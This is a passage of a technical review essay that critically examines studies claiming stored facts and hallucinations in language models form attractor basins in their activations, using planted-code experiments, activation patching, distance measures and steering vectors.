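Nobody knows how often the Eiffel Tower appeared in a model's training data, or how many places in its weights help to produce the answer "Paris", so it is hard to say what disturbing that belief should do. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They gave each of 1,600 made-up entities, named E000000 to E001599, a random five-digit code, trained a model to recite the codes, and then contradicted them in the prompt. They conclude that learned facts form basins of attraction in the model's activations. This is the most direct test of the theory, but its evidence about behaviour is much stronger than its evidence for basins.

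Liang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers. They kept its original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small additions to chosen weight matrices. An adapter replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B has only eight columns and A has eight rows. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

They put adapters in the query and key weights, the value weights, the MLP weights, or all of these. The query and key weights determine which tokens attention draws on, and the value weights determine what it copies from them. With adapters only in the MLP weights, the model needed 8,260 training steps to learn the codes, compared with 17,240 for the value weights and 30,620 for the query and key weights. This fits the view that models store facts mainly in their MLPs.

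### Codes learned in one wording

In the first training regime, every question had the form "Q: What is E000836's code? A:" and was repeated 100 times per entity. All four versions of the model then gave the right code every time. When Liang and colleagues changed the word order or turned the question into a sentence to complete, accuracy fell to 0%. These codes barely count as beliefs in the sense used here, because a belief has to hold across different questions.

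When the prompt supplied a different code, the stored code never appeared in the answer, even when the model had instructions to use its own knowledge. The model either copied the code in the prompt or wrote something that matched neither code. The table gives the share of answers that contained the code from the prompt.

| Weights trained | No code stored for this entity | A different code stored | The same code stored |
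|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Value | 92% | 87.5% | 53% |
| MLP | 39% | 59% | 63% |
| All of these | 30% | 40.5% | 20% |

The training probably damaged the model's ability to copy. This explains the errors more simply than competition between basins, which is how Liang and colleagues describe conflict. If competition were the main cause, the model should copy best when the two codes agree and worst when they differ. But the value version and the version with all weights trained did worst when the codes agreed, and the MLP version did worst when there was no stored code to compete with. The MLP version often got four digits right and the fifth wrong, turning 93810 into 93819. The version with all weights trained wrote the first four digits of 16863 and then drifted into text about "Fourth Street". The last column has only 30 queries per version, but the drop from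 87.5% to 53% is too large to attribute to chance.

### Robust storage and reading the context

The second regime used 53 templates, including direct questions, chat exchanges and unfinished sentences. Trained on these, the MLP version recalled the codes in any format, including wordings it had not seen. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) likewise found that training on varied examples makes a fact more usable than repeating one statement does.

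But the same model stopped reading codes from the context. It copied a code from the prompt more than 99% of the time with the adapter off, and 0% of the time with the adapter on and an entity it had never seen.

The training data may explain why the model ignored the prompt. In every example with a code as its answer, that code had to come from the weights. One template read "Given the list below, what is the code for E000836?" and no list followed. Seven templates surrounded the question with irrelevant remarks, such as one about the weather, and a tenth of all examples began with an extra distracting sentence. A model that ignores everything except the entity's name would score perfectly on such data. Deep attractors formed by the stored facts would not explain the same behavior for entities the model has never seen, because those have no stored code.

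Other work suggests the same. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples whose answers depend on the context are rare in three common training sets, and linked this to models giving less weight to the user's text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a result by Goyal and colleagues that training a model on questions it can answer without the context increases its reliance on stored knowledge. Training can also increase reliance on context. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models trained with more context became more accurate when the prompt supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when it contained nothing useful or contradicted that answer.

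The trade-off between robust storage and reading from the prompt is real, but it seems to depend on what the training examples reward. These results don't show that a model must lose its ability to read in order to store facts robustly. The obvious control is to mix in examples whose answer is in the prompt and see whether the stored codes stay robust. In any case, anyone who plants a correction with varied training should test whether the model still reads new information about other subjects.

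### What happens during a direct conflict

When the prompt contradicted a code learned with 53 templates, the model gave the stored code's first digit about 77% of the time, and each later digit less often than the one before. The attractor account predicts that after a wrong digit, the later digits will return to the stored code, but on average they moved away from it. Ordinary copying explains this fairly well, because a first digit taken from the prompt makes the rest of the prompt's code the natural continuation.

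The 77% figure also comes from only one way of asking the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with contexts that contradicted real facts, such as national capitals. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues also compared the activations under conflict with those from two reference runs, one in which the model recalled the stored code and one in which it copied the code in the prompt. With 53-template training, the activations stayed much closer to the recall run at every digit. But the conflict and recall runs both used the adapter, which the model needs to recall the stored code, while the copying run had it switched off. Two runs with the same adapter are likely to have similar activations whatever they output. The result is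 also hard to reconcile with the behaviour, since recall declined even though the activations stayed close to the recall run.

Throughout the conflict, the entropy of the output stayed flat. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and about 0.1 when two tokens split the probability 98 to 2. So the model showed no sign of uncertainty as its recall got worse.

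Confidence of this kind doesn't require attractors. A model scores every possible token before turning the scores into probabilities. Liang and colleagues found that entropy drops below 0.1 once the top score leads the second by about 5. On wrong answers, the size of this lead roughly follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is D, the share of wrong answers given with such confidence should be about

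C = e^(−5/D)

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, D is 0.86 on a set of trivia questions, so C should be 0.3%, which matches the observed value. For the 14-billion-parameter version, D is 3.01 and the formula gives 19%, against an observed 21%. The larger model makes fewer mistakes but is more often confident when it makes one. The derivation uses only the scores and does not refer to basins.

### The distance-to-basin measure

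Since entropy misses confident errors, Liang and colleagues looked at the activations instead. For each stored fact i, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over a few wordings of the question and called the average mᵢ the centre of a basin. For a new question with activation h, they computed the distance to the nearest centre:

δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

They took h just before the model wrote the first digit. The average distance was 22 for trained entities, 35 for trained entities when the question used a new wording, and 133 for entities the model had never seen.

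They evaluated the measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three correct answers have distances of 20, 25 and 60, and two wrong ones have 50 and 130, the correct answer has the smaller distance in five of the six pairs (the exception is 60 against 50), so the AUROC is 0.83.

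| Test | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 450 questions about planted codes | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| 196 natural questions, no adapter | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA, 817 questions, no adapter | 0.858 | 0.656 |

The two measures can perform very differently as filters, even though they look almost equally good in the first row. About 13% of the made-up answers for unknown entities had near-zero entropy, so an entropy filter strict enough to catch every made-up answer would also reject 99.5% of the correct ones, while a distance filter that caught them all would reject no correct answers.

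Distance worked poorly on conflicts, with an AUROC below 0.75. In 96% of these cases, the nearest centre belonged to the entity in the question, yet only 32% of the answers counted as correct. Liang and colleagues regard this as a success for their account, which holds that the conflict plays out over later digits. But conflicts are the cases that matter to someone trying to change a belief, and in them being near the right centre does not ensure that the model recalls the right code.

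### Is closeness to a centre evidence of a basin?

The perfect score on natural questions is the main argument that basins exist in ordinary models too, but it is weaker than it looks. The questions asked for capitals, official languages and continents, and the model answered 149 of the 196 correctly. Liang and colleagues built centres from those 149 answers only, then measured how far all 196 questions were from these centres. All of the correct answers, and none of the wrong ones, therefore had a centre made from their own question.

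This can produce a perfect score without any structure in the model. Suppose that three wordings of each question produce unrelated activations, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The average of the three is 0.82 from each of them and 1.15 from the activation for any other question. If the test uses one of the three wordings, every correct answer will be closer to a centre than every wrong one. Any choice of 149 questions would give the same result. A fair test would leave a question out when building the centres, or also build centres for the wrong answers.

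The mix of topics also raises the score. The model got 115 of the 120 capitals right but only 34 of the other 76 questions, so a predictor that only checked whether a question asks for a capital would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

When Liang and colleagues built centres from capitals alone and tested the measure on other topics, it largely failed. Its AUROC was 0.528 for continents, close to chance, and 0.171 for languages, where correct answers tended to lie further from a centre than wrong ones. A small network trained to predict the distance on capitals did better, with an AUROC of 0.887 on the two other topics together, so it may have learned something more general than distance to particular facts.

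TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has the same problem. The model answered only 59 of the 817 questions correctly, and the centres came from those 59. Centres built from capitals gave 0.476, which is no better than guessing. Liang and colleagues suggest that a misconception may have a well-formed basin of its own. That is plausible, and it would mean that distance to a basin can't show whether an answer is true.

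The planted codes provide better evidence because the same procedure sometimes failed on them. After one-template training of the MLP weights, the AUROC was 0.948 with 25 entities and 0.434 with 1,600, although the model still recalled all 1,600 codes. After 53-template training, the AUROC was 0.993. Varied training therefore seems to bring different wordings of a question together and keep known entities apart from unknown ones. But if a basin produces recall, then distance does not measure the basin, because recall was perfect even when the AUROC was 0.434.

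A separate experiment leads to the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues trained another adapter alongside a small network that predicts distances, and the model again recalled every code it had learned. Distance separated known from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but the AUROC was only 0.725 at the final layer, the layer used in the main experiment.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

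A model may simply recognise a name it has encountered before. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in activation space that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and showed that these directions affect whether it refuses to answer. A signal like this would distinguish trained codes from unknown ones even if there were no attractor basin.

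In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that such a signal detects some errors much better than others. They divided the errors of Llama-3-8B into two kinds. Some had little to do with the subject, such as a guessed birthplace for an unknown person. Others came from a strong but misleading association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. A probe on the last token's activations distinguished the first kind from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the second with an AUROC of only 0.69. Errors about invented entities that the model has never seen belong to the first kind.

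Two details of the planted-code experiment make familiarity harder to rule out. All the unknown entities that Liang and colleagues quote as examples of made-up answers have names beginning with E002, while the trained names begin with E000 or E001, so one digit is enough to tell them apart. Their description of the data also includes 1,000 unknown entities paired with refusals in the 53-template training, although a note to their list of templates gives the number of refusal examples as zero. The one-template data had no such examples, so some of the improvement from 0.434 to 0.993 could come from direct training on the difference between known and unknown names. Those 1,000 entities would make a good test, since their names appeared in training but the model never learned a code for them. If they lie close to a centre, the measure tracks familiarity.

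For natural questions, there is also a rival explanation, in which all facts share one direction instead of each having its own basin. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models matching pairs of factual and hallucinated text and compared the average activations of the two groups. Position along the direction between these averages separated unseen examples with an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction lowered the AUROC to 0.499. If each fact had its own basin, there would be no reason to expect all the examples to share one shift.

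Such directions are also known to have this problem: they can fail to transfer to other kinds of question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction learned from factual questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and that in two of the models compared, the directions for different kinds of question were almost perpendicular. So the failure of capital centres on other questions is not evidence for separate basins.

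Some of the signal may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that on standard evaluations, a probe on a model's own activations was no better at predicting whether the model answered correctly than a probe on another model's activations. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

### Did anyone iterate the map?

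Liang and colleagues found the centres in this experiment by averaging over prompts, not by repeating an update until the state stopped changing. They treat h → h + MLP(h) as a map with fixed points, but the model applies each MLP only once.

In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) showed that a network's training images can be attractors. They trained a network on 500 images to output the same image it received, until its error was almost zero. Reproducing an image makes it a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor, so they checked how the network responds to small changes around each image. If every eigenvalue of the matrix that describes this response is below 1 in size, small disturbances die out. All 500 images met this condition. (In the one-number system from earlier, the corresponding value is 0.8 at the "Paris"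 attractor and 1.1 at the boundary.) Repeatedly feeding the output back in restored many damaged images, while some ended up as a different training image. They also started the network from 60,000 other inputs and found no attractors other than the training images.

In a two-dimensional example, the boundaries of the mapped basins did not follow ordinary distance. A point can be closest to one stored example and still end up at another, so its distance to a centre does not reliably predict where iteration will take it.

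Some language models allow this kind of test because they pass the residual stream through the same block of layers many times, which Qwen2.5-3B does not do. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured how much the state changes from one pass to the next and how far it is from the state after 128 passes. In Ouro, one of these looped models, the changes became small but the state did not reach a fixed point.

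Liang and colleagues do have some structural evidence. In the middle layers, the response of attention to small changes at the last token is fairly symmetric, and symmetry is one of the conditions in Hopfield's energy proof. But a symmetric map can also push states apart. For example, doubling is symmetric, and it moves every nonzero number away from zero. The result also doesn't cover the MLP weights, where the facts were planted.

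Their best evidence for basins comes from a test in which they added random noise to the input vectors while the model wrote each code, and recorded how often recall failed. Researchers measure basins in associative memories in a similar way. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), for example, uses as its measure the largest amount of corruption from which the network still recovers the pattern.

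| Noise level | Errors, one template | Errors, 53 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 4% | 0% |
| 1% | about 91% | about 6% |
| 2% | — | about 100% |

The percentages understate the noise because they give its size in each of 2,048 dimensions as a share of the input vector's whole length. Across all dimensions combined, noise at the 1% level is about 45% as long as the vector, and noise at the 2% level is about 90% as long. The codes therefore tolerate sizeable noise, varied training roughly doubles that tolerance, and failure is sudden.

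A sharp threshold fits both the attractor account and a lookup that fails once noise makes the entity's name unreadable. The model's behaviour past the threshold favours the lookup. A Hopfield network pushed out of one basin settles in another, but this model's output became more uncertain as the errors increased, so it was not switching cleanly to another stored code.

### Unknown entities and spurious recall

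In a Hopfield network, every starting state ends in some attractor, so the theory predicts that a model given an unknown entity will settle on another entity's code or on a stable blend that nobody stored.

Liang and colleagues followed 60 unknown entities as the model wrote out their codes. By their criterion, 31 were captured by a stored basin and 29 wandered without settling. The captured ones had lower entropy on average (0.16 against 0.44). They explain the wandering by proposing that no basin exists in that region. A Hopfield network has no such regions, although other dynamical systems can wander. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) instead proposes that hallucination has its own basin.

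The word "captured" overstates the result. In a second analysis, Liang and colleagues looked at 100 unknown entities just before the first digit and classed only 9 as heading for a stored basin. Those 9 were about 120 from the nearest centre, compared with 134 for the other 91 and 22 for entities the model knew. They expect the distance to shrink as the model writes more digits, which may explain why the count of 31 in 60 is so much higher.

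After one-template training of the MLP weights on all 1,600 entities, 26.5% of the answers for unknown entities exactly matched a trained entity's code. Random five-digit numbers would match less than 2% of the time, so the model recalls stored codes for the wrong entities. But only about 16% of those matches were to the code of the nearest stored entity.

This is still far more than the 0.06% expected from picking stored codes at random, so closeness may have some influence. In the other 84% of cases, the model gave a code whose centre was not the closest. Liang and colleagues attribute these cases mainly to the output layer's bias towards sequences it has learned to produce. For example, the MLP version gave the code 95991 for two different unknown entities. This repeated answer could be a spurious attractor or just a default output. Telling them apart would require disturbing the model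 while it is producing 95991 and checking whether it returns to that code.

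## Disturbing a model's activations to look for basins

Several groups have run tests of this kind on ordinary language models. The researcher runs a prompt once and records the activations, then runs it again and changes the residual stream at some layer l, either by adding a vector or by patching in an activation from another run. The later layers process the changed state as usual. If h is the undisturbed stream and h′ the disturbed one, the size of the disturbance k layers later is

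Dₖ = ‖h′ₗ₊ₖ − hₗ₊ₖ‖

Dₖ should fall towards zero if the disturbed state is still in the same basin, and grow if the disturbance has crossed the edge.

The one-number system with attractors at 1 ("Paris") and −1 ("Rome") shows what to look for. After 30 steps, roughly the number of layers in a small model, a state that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.98 and one that starts at −0.2 reaches −0.98. A plot of the final state against the starting state is therefore flat on both sides and jumps near zero. After one step, the same two states have only reached 0.22 and −0.22, and the plot is almost a straight line.

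### Stable regions with sharp edges

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found curves of the first shape in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A for the first prompt and B for the second. Then they ran the first prompt again but replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final activation moved.

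One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The most likely next words are "quiet" and "a", respectively. As α rose, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For endings that mean nearly the same, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved roughly in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the "very" and "in" sentences lie in different stable regions, while the "mist" and "dust" sentences lie in the same one.

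Training produces these regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Gemma models were an exception. When the researchers mixed the activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curve was smoother, as expected if settling takes several layers.

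If there is a basin around A, the position of the jump shows how far it extends toward B. A jump at α = 0.5 means that the plateau extends halfway from A to B. This is only an upper limit on the distance to the basin's nearest edge, because the edge may be closer in another direction.

The effect of a disturbance depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Some directions stood for concepts such as gender, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on sentences like "She ran home" from the average on sentences like "He ran home". Other directions were random. Sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to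 about 70 on one measure, and the two concept directions they plot, wealth and gender, had more effect than random ones at every angle in most prompts.

They also pushed along mixtures of two concepts. Let s₁ and s₂ be the pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone, and let x and y be the two components of a mixed push that just breaks it. They fitted

(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1

When the model is equally sensitive to two directions, p = 2 means that a mixture of them has the same effect as either direction alone at the same strength. If p is larger, the mixture has to be stronger, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) for an even mixture. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones, so an even mixture of two concepts had to be about 5% stronger. The effect is small, but p stayed above 2 for concept directions in all six models and under many changes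 to the set-up. As the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts, p fell steadily towards 2.

They interpret this as error correction. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must suppress the interference between them while staying responsive to each one. For someone trying to change a belief, this means that a model can withstand a lot of random noise and still respond to a smaller push in a meaningful direction. Liang and colleagues also tested their planted codes with random noise, so the tolerances they measured may overstate what the codes would survive. However, neither plateau study compared a true answer with a false one, so they don't show that any particular belief has a basin.

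### Other reasons a disturbance can have little effect

A model may turn a range of states into the same output without those states converging. A pass/fail exam has the same plateaus and sharp edge. Scores of 70 and 90 both pass, and one mark decides the result at the boundary, but the scores don't move closer together.

Redundancy can have the same effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, although disturbing the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suggest that many parts of the network contribute separately to the same prediction, so the rest can compensate for a faulty one. This could make the models robust even if their activations don't return to a particular state after being disturbed.

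A disturbed state can also recover by copying information from earlier tokens. Most of these tests disturb only the last token, so the earlier tokens keep their original activations, and attention in later layers can read the lost information from them again. Disturbing every token position would show how much of the recovery depends on this copying.

Some studies have tracked the disturbance through the layers, which is a better test than looking at the output alone. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and found that the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams rose back towards 1. The component of the disturbance along the injected vector decayed exponentially.

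Both measures can show this apparent return to an attractor even when the disturbance hasn't shrunk. The residual stream usually grows as it passes through the layers. If its length rises from 10 to 100 while a disturbance at right angles to it keeps a length of 5, the cosine similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.999. The part of the disturbance along the injected vector can shrink because later layers rotate the disturbance. Only Dₖ itself shows whether the two states are converging. The study uses the recovery to help explain why injections at layer 20 fail to influence the output. But fading alone would make a late injection more likely to influence the output, because it has fewer layers in which to fade.

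In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to a grid of new points and found that the activations tended to return to their usual path, most reliably in the lower layers. This is closer to what the theory predicts. But they tested only one prompt and mapped the path in two of 4,096 dimensions, and states that look close in those two can be far apart in the others.

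Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also raise the possibility that normal activations lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the model pushes stray states back onto it. A disturbance away from the surface would then die out, while one along it, such as from "Paris" to "Rome", might persist at any size. The surface would be an attractor, but the individual beliefs on it would not have their own basins.

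### Is a false completion harder to leave than a true one?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar directly tests how truth relates to basins, and argues that a hallucination, a fluent but false output, is a basin that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61 prompts. Some asked for facts, some contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), and some mentioned invented people, treaties or theorems. The rest were common misconceptions, multi-step questions and arithmetic. The model completed each prompt 20 times with some randomness, and a program labelled each completion true, false or neither by searching for listed phrases. Twenty-seven prompts produced at least two true and two false completions. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, produced 3 true completions (Naypyidaw) and 17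 false ones, such as Yangon.

The true and false runs had identical predictions before the first token. One token later, the predictions differed sharply in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar calls this an immediate commitment, but predictions would diverge like this with or without basins, because a different first token changes the input for the next step.

For eight of the 27 prompts, Akarlar took a run with a true completion and a run with a false one, and copied the activation at the first generated token from one to the other, one layer at a time. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction, three per prompt. Copying from a false run into a true run made the completion false in up to 87.5% of trials (at layer 20), but copying from a true run into a false run made it true in at most 33.3% (at layer 24).

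Each of these two figures is the highest from 28 layers. The average across layers was about 68% for corruption and 16% for repair. If every layer's true rate were the average and all trials were independent, the highest layer would still match or exceed the reported peak more than half the time, for both corruption and repair. The peaks also did not repeat. In another part of the study, patching layer 20 at the same token gave a corruption rate of 58.3% instead of 87.5%. The repair rate for that layer and token was 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in three parts of the study.

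The evidence that repair improves with sustained patching is just as weak. Patching layer 20 for one token repaired 3 of 24 completions, and patching it for four tokens in a row repaired 8 (33.3%). Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six. In another run, the one-token patch repaired 29.2% of completions, close to the four-token result.

A gap of 68% to 16% would still be large, but it needs a control, and all of Akarlar's controls measure how often false runs become true. Patching a false run with a true run's activation from an unrelated prompt gave a true completion in 12.5% of trials, as did patching it with an activation from another false run of the same prompt. Sampling the prompt again without a patch gave a true completion 10.4% of the time. Nobody measured how often a true run turns false with a patch from another true run or with no patch.

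The layer-by-layer results suggest what such a control would find. Adding up all 28 layers gives 672 trials in each direction:

| Patch | Ended true | Ended false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activation into a false run | 107 | 452 | 113 |
| False activation into a true run | 104 | 457 | 111 |

Runs that started out true ended true about as often as runs that started out false. If the two kinds of run were in different basins, and a patch sometimes failed to move them out, the starting point should have affected the outcome. The simplest explanation is that each patched trial in effect produced a fresh completion, and fresh completions of these prompts are usually false. The reported asymmetry would then come from the choice of prompts.

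The unpatched completions support this. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of them were false and 32% were true. Even the eight prompts with the fewest true completions averaged 16% true, the same as the average repair rate. So patching repaired no more completions, on average, than resampling would be expected to.

A true run could turn false without a push, because its first word may not commit the model to a true completion. In one example about the Amazon, both the true and the false completion begin with "it", and the correction that the river doesn't flow through Europe comes only later.

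Akarlar also used the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything, to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false completion. The predictions correlated at 0.78 with the actual rates. Within individual categories of prompt, however, the correlation was −0.05 for invented entities and −0.20 for false premises. The activations therefore seem to carry information mainly about the prompt's category.

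One preliminary result does look like a return to a basin after a disturbance. Akarlar found a direction that distinguished true from false runs with about 80% accuracy and removed it from the residual stream during generation. The signal reappeared within two or three steps, and the model kept hallucinating. An attractor would produce this recovery, but so would recomputing the signal from the prompt and the false words already generated.

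### Basins defined by averages

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) offer a more formal theory, in which a model hallucinates when it loses track of its input and falls back on a default state. To find that state, they average the activations at each layer over 1,000 prompts that carry almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello". They define the hallucination basin at layer l as a ball of radius r around that layer's average, μ⁽ˡ⁾. States that enter the basin should stay in it through the later layers and lead to the same output regardless of the prompt.

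Their trapping theorem says when this happens. Suppose that every layer from l₁ onwards brings any state in the ball closer to the centre, multiplying its distance by at most some factor c below 1. A state that enters the ball at layer l₁ then satisfies

‖h⁽ˡ⁾ − μ⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ c^(l − l₁) r

With c = 0.9, the distance after ten layers is at most 35% of r. The theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains nearly all of its conclusion. Researchers would still need to show that real layers contract in this way.

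Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive the contraction from the structure of a layer. They write the factor as

c = N(1 + A + M)

where N, A and M limit how much normalisation, attention and the MLP can stretch a small difference. They assume that N is below 1, but this isn't enough. With N = 0.9 and A = M = 0.5, c is 1.8 and the layer can push states apart. They say that a suitable choice of radius brings c below 1, but 1 + A + M is at least 1 for any radius, so N would have to be small enough to compensate. The derivation also assumes that each layer normalises the stream after adding to it, whereas Llama and Qwen models normalise only the copy that each block reads.

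The theory's centres are averages over uninformative prompts, but in their experiments Cherukuri and Varshney averaged the activations of examples labelled true and, separately, of examples labelled false. They then checked how well the distances to these two averages separated new true examples from false ones. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer. The questions in HaluEval QA and MuSiQue have one right answer, unlike TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions.

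| Model | HaluEval QA | MuSiQue | TruthfulQA | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.607 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | — | 0.944 | — |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | — | 0.939 | — |

In the four smaller models, correct and incorrect outputs separate better on single-answer questions than on misconceptions or summaries. Cherukuri and Varshney explain that a factual question has one right answer and failures collapse to the default state, whereas a misconception is itself a confident memory and looks like any other. The order is reversed in the two larger models. Each was tested on only 1,000 examples, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and the theory doesn't explain the reversal.

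The perfect scores probably come from the wording of the answers rather than from basins. On MuSiQue, three models reached 1.000, all at layer 1 or 3, whereas a basin that forms through repeated contraction should become clearer in later layers. The prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval QA include an answer, so the model seems to be reading true and false answers written by others. If these differ in length or style, they could be separable in the first few layers.

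A second theorem fits the data poorly. It gives a lower bound on the ratio of how widely true states spread to how widely false ones do, and this bound rises with the number of valid answers if its constant stays the same. The measured ratio instead falls, from between 1.8 and 10 on single-answer questions to between 1.0 and 1.5 on summaries, which have many valid answers.

Cherukuri and Varshney also steered the models. Pushing true states towards the average false state raised the probability of hallucination more than pushing them in a random direction did, and pushing the other way lowered it. This probability came from a classifier they had trained to distinguish true from false activations. Moving an activation towards the average of one class will usually raise such a classifier's probability for that class, whatever the model goes on to write. The tests inside a running model used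 five prompts. They show that steering changes the classifier's output, but showing that it changes the model's answers would require counting true and false answers in the text.

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) also uses averages, but for topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom are worded very differently but produce activations that cluster together at layer 24. Chytas and Singh describe the layers as a contraction towards a "Lord of the Rings" attractor, which they estimate as the average activation. They also fitted a single contracting map that, applied repeatedly, roughly reproduces the movement from the first layer to the cluster. Since they allowed only contracting maps, the fit can't show that the model itself contracts.

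The averages are useful in practice. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score for Llama-2-7B from 71.6 to 37.7. In models that describe images, adding the state from the first generated token at every later step reduced the number of invented objects. Chytas and Singh think these models drift from a visual attractor to a text-only one, which would mean that a model doesn't stay near the visual attractor unless the visual state is repeatedly added. The clusters correspond to topics rather than beliefs, so "Gandalf is a wizard" and "Gandalf is a hobbit" would presumably belong to the same one.

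### Is a hallucination a basin or the lack of one?

Akarlar places a false answer inside a basin, as do Cherukuri and Varshney. Liang and colleagues instead attribute it to the lack of a basin, because the model never learned the fact and its state wanders. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) compares hallucinations to spurious attractors, which are stable states that form where stored memories interfere. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues, without using dynamics, that a model with limited memory can't distinguish all non-facts from facts, so the best use of its memory gives some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Very small transformers, with 2 layers and at most 33,085 parameters, qualitatively matched this prediction.

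Part of the disagreement arises because the accounts consider different kinds of error. When a model says that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, it repeats a learned association, since Yangon used to be the capital. That answer could have its own basin, which competes with Naypyidaw's. When the model describes the "Edict of Valstrom", which Akarlar invented, there is no true answer to compete with. Akarlar's account says that the model lacks a correct attractor in such cases. The accounts can therefore agree about Yangon, but they conflict over questions about things the model has never encountered.

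| Account | Where unknown questions lead | After a small push |
|---|---|---|
| **Default basin** (Cherukuri and Varshney) | To one region, whatever the question is about. | The state returns and the answer stays the same. |
| **No basin** (Liang and colleagues) | Far from the stored facts, without settling. | The push persists and the answer often changes. |
| **Spurious attractor** (*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*) | To a stable blend of stored facts. | The state returns to the same blend. |
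| **Limited memory** (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*) | Sometimes to the same high confidence as a known fact. | No prediction. |

None of the studies has measured the last column for unknown questions. Planted codes would be best for measuring it, because the experimenter knows exactly which entities the model has learned. The experimenter would let the model begin a made-up code, disturb its activations by increasing amounts, and record Dₖ at each layer and whether the same code comes out. Learned codes would be tested the same way for comparison. If made-up codes stay the same under equally large disturbances, they have basins. If they change under disturbances that leave learned codes unchanged, the account without basins is right, at least for this kind of error.

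The default-basin account can also be tested without disturbing the activations. If it is right, activations for different unknown names should move closer together from layer to layer and end up near the average for uninformative prompts.

Such tests also need a control that the patching study lacks, which is to continue the same run without a patch or with a patch from another run of the same kind. As with hysteresis, they also have to separate the effects of activations and text, in this case by putting the word "Yangon" into a fresh prompt. If the fresh run is just as hard to turn back to Naypyidaw, the original run's activations added nothing, and any basin is a property of the loop of generated text.

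## Steering vectors: does a pushed belief return?

Steering can keep pushing a model in one direction for as long as it generates text, whereas patching disturbs it at chosen moments. Researchers can therefore use steering to test whether a belief returns during the push as well as after it stops.

### How to build and scale a steering vector

Steering vectors usually come from two sets of text that differ in one respect, such as sentences that place landmarks in Rome and sentences that place them in Paris. The researcher runs each text through the model, records the activation at the last token in one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

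v = mean(Rome) − mean(Paris)

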